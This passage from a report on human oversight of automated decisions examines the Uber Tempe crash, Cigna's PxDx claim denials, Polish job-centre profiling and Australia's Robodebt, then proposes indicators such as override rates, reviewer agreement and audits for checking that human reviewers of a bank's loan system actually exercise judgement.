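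Nobody had certified any of these four systems as an AI application, and all of them were in use before the German audit catalogue appeared in 2021. The cases are therefore evidence about oversight, but they provide little evidence about how well certificates work. Only the car used a trained model. The other three applied fixed rules or scores, but they raise the same question of whether a person could correct the result.

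### The test driver who looked away

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car that Uber had fitted with an automated driving system killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The operator in the driver's seat was supposed to watch the road, keep her hands over the wheel and a foot over the brake, and take over in an emergency. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), she was streaming a television show on her phone and spent nearly a third of the trip looking down.

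The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted that she would cross the car's path. With 1.2 seconds left, it determined that a collision was imminent, but Uber had programmed it to delay hard braking for one second, to guard against false alarms and let the operator take over. After that second, the car could no longer avoid her, and Uber had designed the system not to brake hard if that would only lessen the impact. The operator looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

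The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to start reacting, probably enough to avoid the crash or reduce its force. This operator had already completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode. The NTSB regards her long distraction as a typical effect of complacency, which grows when a system rarely fails.

Uber had also removed other protections. It switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving, partly because the Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations of the woman's movement. About five months before the crash, Uber stopped sending a second operator in each car. A camera filmed the remaining operator, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. The few checks they made between April 2017 and February 2018 caught 18 operators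 breaking the rule on phones.

Arizona did not require Uber to apply for permission to test. An assessor could have exposed the weakness by measuring how long operators looked away from the road in a random sample of the recordings. After the crash, Uber put a second person back in the car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift. It also installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor when the driver looks away for several seconds.

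### Doctors who signed denials in batches

At the US health insurer Cigna, doctors known as medical directors are supposed to decide whether a treatment was medically necessary. A system called PxDx ("procedure-to-diagnosis") checks the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those Cigna accepts for that test or treatment. If the diagnosis isn't on the list, the claim goes to a medical director, who can sign the denial.

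In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported, from internal records, that Cigna's doctors had denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, averaging 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. A former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to submit 50 denials.

Cigna disputes this account. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), a court filing setting out both sides' positions, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says doctors approved denials after reviewing the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) also denies that PxDx is an algorithm.

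According to the same records, one medical director denied 121,000 claims in the first two months of 2022, a figure that doesn't depend on the disputed average. If she had done nothing else for 40 eight-hour days, she would have had less than ten seconds per claim. That may be enough time to confirm that two codes don't match, but it is hardly enough to judge whether a patient needed a test.

The difference matters in court because the patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide. In March 2025 a federal judge rejected Cigna's reading of this promise. Courthouse News quotes him as saying that, under that reading, an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". The ruling let part of the case continue but did not settle how the doctors worked, because at this stage a court generally assumes that the plaintiffs' allegations are true. *Order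 Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025) also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits and found that PxDx had not handled the insurance claims of three of the six plaintiffs. In August 2026 the parties were still gathering evidence, and the trial was set for November 2027, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026).

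Dividing the hours available by the number of files, as the bank did for its loan reviewers, would have revealed this problem before launch. ProPublica found that Cigna's medical directors received monthly scorecards showing how fast they had cleared their PxDx cases, so the company could have repeated the calculation every month.

### Counsellors who almost never changed a category

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used software to decide how much help each unemployed person could get. Staff entered answers from an interview, and the software gave each answer between 0 and 8 points, according to GISWatch, a publication on digital rights. The total put the person in one of three profiles. The Berlin research institute HIIG reports that 2% of unemployed people were in profile I, 65% in II and 33% in III. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* explains that single mothers, people with disabilities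 and people in rural areas were more likely to end up in profile III, which reduced their chances of assistance.

Counsellors were allowed to change the profile but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred, according to the Polish digital rights group Panoptykon. A very accurate system could also lead to so few changes. But in the government's own evaluation, as described by AlgorithmWatch, 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work and 80% wanted the system changed. Many staff evidently thought poorly of the profiles and left them in place anyway.

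HIIG notes that the rules made it difficult to change someone's category. The EDPS used the Polish system as an example in its 2025 report on human oversight. Law firm Simmons & Simmons' summary, *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, lists reasons people with formal authority may still defer to a system, including fear of the consequences and respect for its apparent expertise.

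An assessor could have asked counsellors to choose a profile for 50 people before seeing the software's choice. If they disagreed with the software in ten of those cases, yet changed fewer than one in a hundred of its choices in their daily work, something other than their judgement was stopping them from making changes. The assessor could then have counted the steps and signatures that a change required.

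A mainly formal legal objection, rather than the lack of overrides, ended the system. Poland's Human Rights Commissioner argued before the Constitutional Court that parliament should have specified in law which data the tool could use.

### Debts that went out before anyone checked them

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, looked for welfare recipients who had been overpaid. It compared the yearly income recorded by the tax office with the income recipients had reported each fortnight. If it had no fortnightly pay records, it spread the yearly income evenly across the year.

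Suppose someone earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then loses her job and lives on benefits for the second half. Averaging her income over the year gives A$1,000 for every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing. She appears to have hidden income, although everything she reported was true.

Officials had previously investigated such mismatches themselves, for example by asking employers for pay records. Under the automated scheme, recipients had to prove that the calculation was wrong, often with payslips several years old. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from roughly 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of that sum. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was neither fair nor legal.

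The department could have found the weakness by asking Baum and Laux's question: what happens if the person does nothing? If no official acted, the debt letter went out. The department could also have recalculated a hundred debts by hand from real payslips before sending any letters.

### Moral crumple zones and humanwashing

When oversight fails, people often blame the person closest to the machine. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 paper of that name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator who had little control over the system's behavior takes the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

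The Uber crash fits this description in part. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge the company, while the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of supervised probation. She chose to watch a television show, but not to work alone, switch off the Volvo's emergency braking or leave the recordings unwatched. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak supervision of operators among the contributing factors. Punishing only the operator would have left both problems in place for the next one. For this reason, the EDPS checklist recommends a root-cause analysis after each failure instead of a search for a scapegoat.

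More recently, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticized what companies promise beforehand. In *Humanwashing*, they compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing, in which a company advertises its environmental virtues and keeps quiet about the damage it does. They argue that the phrase reassures people without telling them what the human sees, when she can intervene or whether intervening has any effect.

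Wilson and colleagues also object to the word "loop". In a robot, information flows from the sensors to a controller, and instructions flow back to the motors, so a person can be part of a literal loop. A loan decision has no such loop, because the result doesn't normally go back to the sources of the data. This objection is less important than their demand for evidence, because Baum and Laux have shown that the phrase "human in the loop" can have a precise meaning, which a company could use honestly. Wilson and colleagues' practical test is to ask what effect the human has and whether anyone has shown it. If there is no evident effect, they consider the claim of a human in the loop likely to be humanwashing.

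The law can give companies a reason to mention a human role without going into detail. Wilson and colleagues point to the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, which excluded systems in which a human played a role.

Neither criticism is a reason to stop naming responsible people. A named person with real authority gives customers someone to turn to and staff someone to warn. ProPublica reported that Cigna, Nick van Terheyden's insurer, refused to pay for his $350 blood test, and that a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal. An independent doctor then read his medical record and found the test justified, and Cigna paid. Naming someone on a form should guarantee that they, like the independent doctor, can see the evidence and change the outcome.

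Organisations should therefore also name the people who control the reviewer's working conditions. At the bank, the manager who decides how many reviewers to employ should answer for errors caused by rushed reviews. Otherwise the bank could cut the team in half and discipline the remaining reviewers for what they miss.

### What to measure after certification

Much of the evidence in these cases existed long before the scandals. Uber had the recordings, Cigna had the scorecards and Polish officials could count the overrides. The EDPS wants organisations to choose indicators for oversight, review them regularly and report them to management. The bank could use five such indicators.

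| Indicator | Warning sign | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | A rate far from what the certification test predicts | A low rate fits both good software and careless reviewers |
| Review time | Many decisions made faster than anyone could read the file | A normal time doesn't prove attention |
| Agreement between reviewers | Reviewers override different files | Agreement looks high whenever overrides are rare |
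| Outcomes of complaints | Several successful complaints with the same cause | Most people never complain |
| Audit of accepted outputs | Wrong outputs that reviewers let through | A small sample can miss rare errors |

The certification test tells the bank roughly what override rate to expect. In the notation of the seeded-error test, reviewers should override a share of

*p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*.

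If 5% of a system's recommendations are wrong, and reviewers override 80% of the wrong ones and 2% of the correct ones, the overall override rate is 5.9%. If the rate falls to 1%, either the software has improved or the reviewers have become worse at spotting errors. If it is much higher than expected, DLA Piper suggests checking for a poorly calibrated system, a task that is too complex, inadequate training or a confusing interface. The EDPS says a system that needs frequent human correction shouldn't be in use until it is fixed.

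An individual reviewer's override rate varies a good deal by chance. Each of the bank's 12 reviewers handles about 500 refusals a month, so at a 1% override rate each would average five overrides. An equally careful reviewer would still make one or none in about one month in 25. In a team of 12, this would happen to at least one reviewer in roughly four months out of ten. A manager should therefore look at the files before accusing anyone.

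The bank should look at the distribution of review times, not just the average. An average of 12 minutes could mean that reviewers spend 22 minutes on half the files and two on the rest. The log of opened documents also helps, because recorded review time can include time when a file is open but the reviewer is at lunch.

Agreement between reviewers needs a correction for chance. Suppose two reviewers independently decide the same 1,000 files, and each overrides ten. If they have eight of those overrides in common, they agree on 99.6% of the files. If they have none in common, they still agree on 98%. Statisticians use Cohen's kappa to separate such cases:

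*κ* = (*observed agreement* − *chance agreement*) / (1 − *chance agreement*).

Two people who each override 1% of files at random would agree on 98.02% of them. Kappa is therefore about 0.8, a good score, for the reviewers with eight overrides in common, and about zero for those with none. The second result would show the bank that its reviewers have no shared idea of what a wrong recommendation looks like, even though 98% agreement would look excellent in a report to management.

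Complaints reveal mistakes that the bank's staff and its software may both make, but only a minority of people complain. Cigna estimated in an internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 5% of wrongly refused loan customers complained, there would be 20 wrong refusals for every justified complaint. The number of complaints may also rise because the bank has made complaining easier, so the share that succeed and the reasons for them matter more than the total.

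The UK data protection regulator (ICO) expects organisations to log what reviewers considered as well as what they decided. Its *Human review* also asks for a way to reopen decisions, for example if a reviewer turns out to have been unreliable. Without such a process, a bank might retrain a careless reviewer but leave her past refusals in force.

### Two ways to reach a 1% override rate

DLA Piper notes that a system with almost no overrides may be performing very well, or people may be relying on it too much. Suppose the bank's software recommends 6,000 refusals in a month and reviewers correctly overturn 60 (1%). The table shows two situations that would produce this result.

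| | Excellent software | Absent reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 66 | 300 |
| What reviewers do | Read every file | Read one file in five and click through the rest |
| Wrong recommendations overturned | 60 | 60 |
| Override rate | 1% | 1% |
| Wrong refusals sent to customers | 6 | 240 |
| Hit rate | 91% | 20% |

The override rate is the same in both situations, but in the second, 40 times as many customers are wrongly refused a loan. To detect the difference, the bank has to check the 5,940 refusals that reviewers accepted, because a more precise count of overrides would not reveal it.

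Each month, a loan officer from outside the team could decide 100 of these files, picked at random, without seeing the recommendation or the reviewer's verdict. At 12 minutes a file, this takes 20 hours. If the software is excellent, she would find no wrong refusals in about nine months out of ten. She would find four a month on average if the reviewers aren't checking the files, with a less than 2% chance of finding none. A third person should settle any disagreement, since the loan officer can be wrong too.

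The audit also lets the bank estimate the hit rate in daily work. If *R* is the number of justified overrides, *A* the number of accepted outputs and *e* the share of accepted outputs that the audit finds to be wrong, then

*h* ≈ *R* / (*R* + *e* × *A*).

When reviewers are absent, *e* is about 4%, so the estimate is 60 / (60 + 240), or 20%. The bank should also audit the overrides, because *R* must include only justified ones.

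A month's audit that finds no errors in 100 files is weak evidence, because the error rate among accepted refusals could still be as high as 3% at 95% confidence, or about 175 wrong refusals a month. Three such months would lower that limit to 1%, provided nothing had changed in between. For its own log reviews, the EDPS gives a 10% sample as an example and asks that the sample include different kinds of outcome, so the bank should audit accepted approvals too.

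A seeded-error test can distinguish the two situations faster than an audit, but an audit covers ordinary days, when reviewers didn't know anyone would check their work.

### When to reopen the certificate

A certificate describes a model as used by particular people under particular conditions. The EDPS wants organisations to re-examine human oversight whenever they update the system. DLA Piper lists new data sources and changed workflows as further reasons to do so. Gaube and colleagues mention model drift, in which performance declines over time, so a system can need reassessment even if nobody has changed it.

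The bank and its certifier should agree in advance which changes count. The thresholds in this table are only examples.

| Change | Threshold | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Model | A new version changes more than 1% of recommendations on a fixed set of old files, or makes a new kind of error | Reviewer training and the seeded-error test |
| Applicants or data | The bank adds a loan product, a customer group or a data source | The risk analysis and an audit of the new cases |
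| Volume | Files for review exceed 360 a day for a week | The calculation of staff and time |
| Staffing | A third of the reviewers have joined since the last test, or reviewers take on another task | The seeded-error test, with the current team |
| Working conditions | Managers introduce a speed target or a new bonus | The review of incentives and an extra audit |
| Monitoring results | The estimated hit rate falls below the certified minimum | The whole assessment of oversight |

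The volume threshold of 360 files leaves no margin, because it is the most the present team can handle. A modest advertising campaign could push volume above it. Volume can also grow through a decision that looks technical. According to ProPublica, Cigna estimated in 2014 that adding a single nerve test to its PxDx list would produce more than 17,800 additional denials a year.

Some changes should trigger a review of the certificate before they take effect. When Uber went from two operators per car to one, it also introduced a tablet that made it easier to record unusual events. The NTSB found that the tablet simplified the task, but that the remaining operator had more to do and now had to look away from the road to use it. Managers could still have presented the change as an equipment improvement. Under this rule, a certifier who had approved cars with two operators would have had to test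 the new arrangement before Uber adopted it.

Small changes can add up without any of them reaching a threshold. If the provider updates the model every month and each version changes 0.5% of recommendations, the software could differ noticeably from the certified version within a year. The bank should therefore compare each new version with the one the assessor tested, rather than with last month's. It should also compare its current review team with the one in place at certification, since a team of 12 that replaces one reviewer every two months will have replaced half its members after a year.
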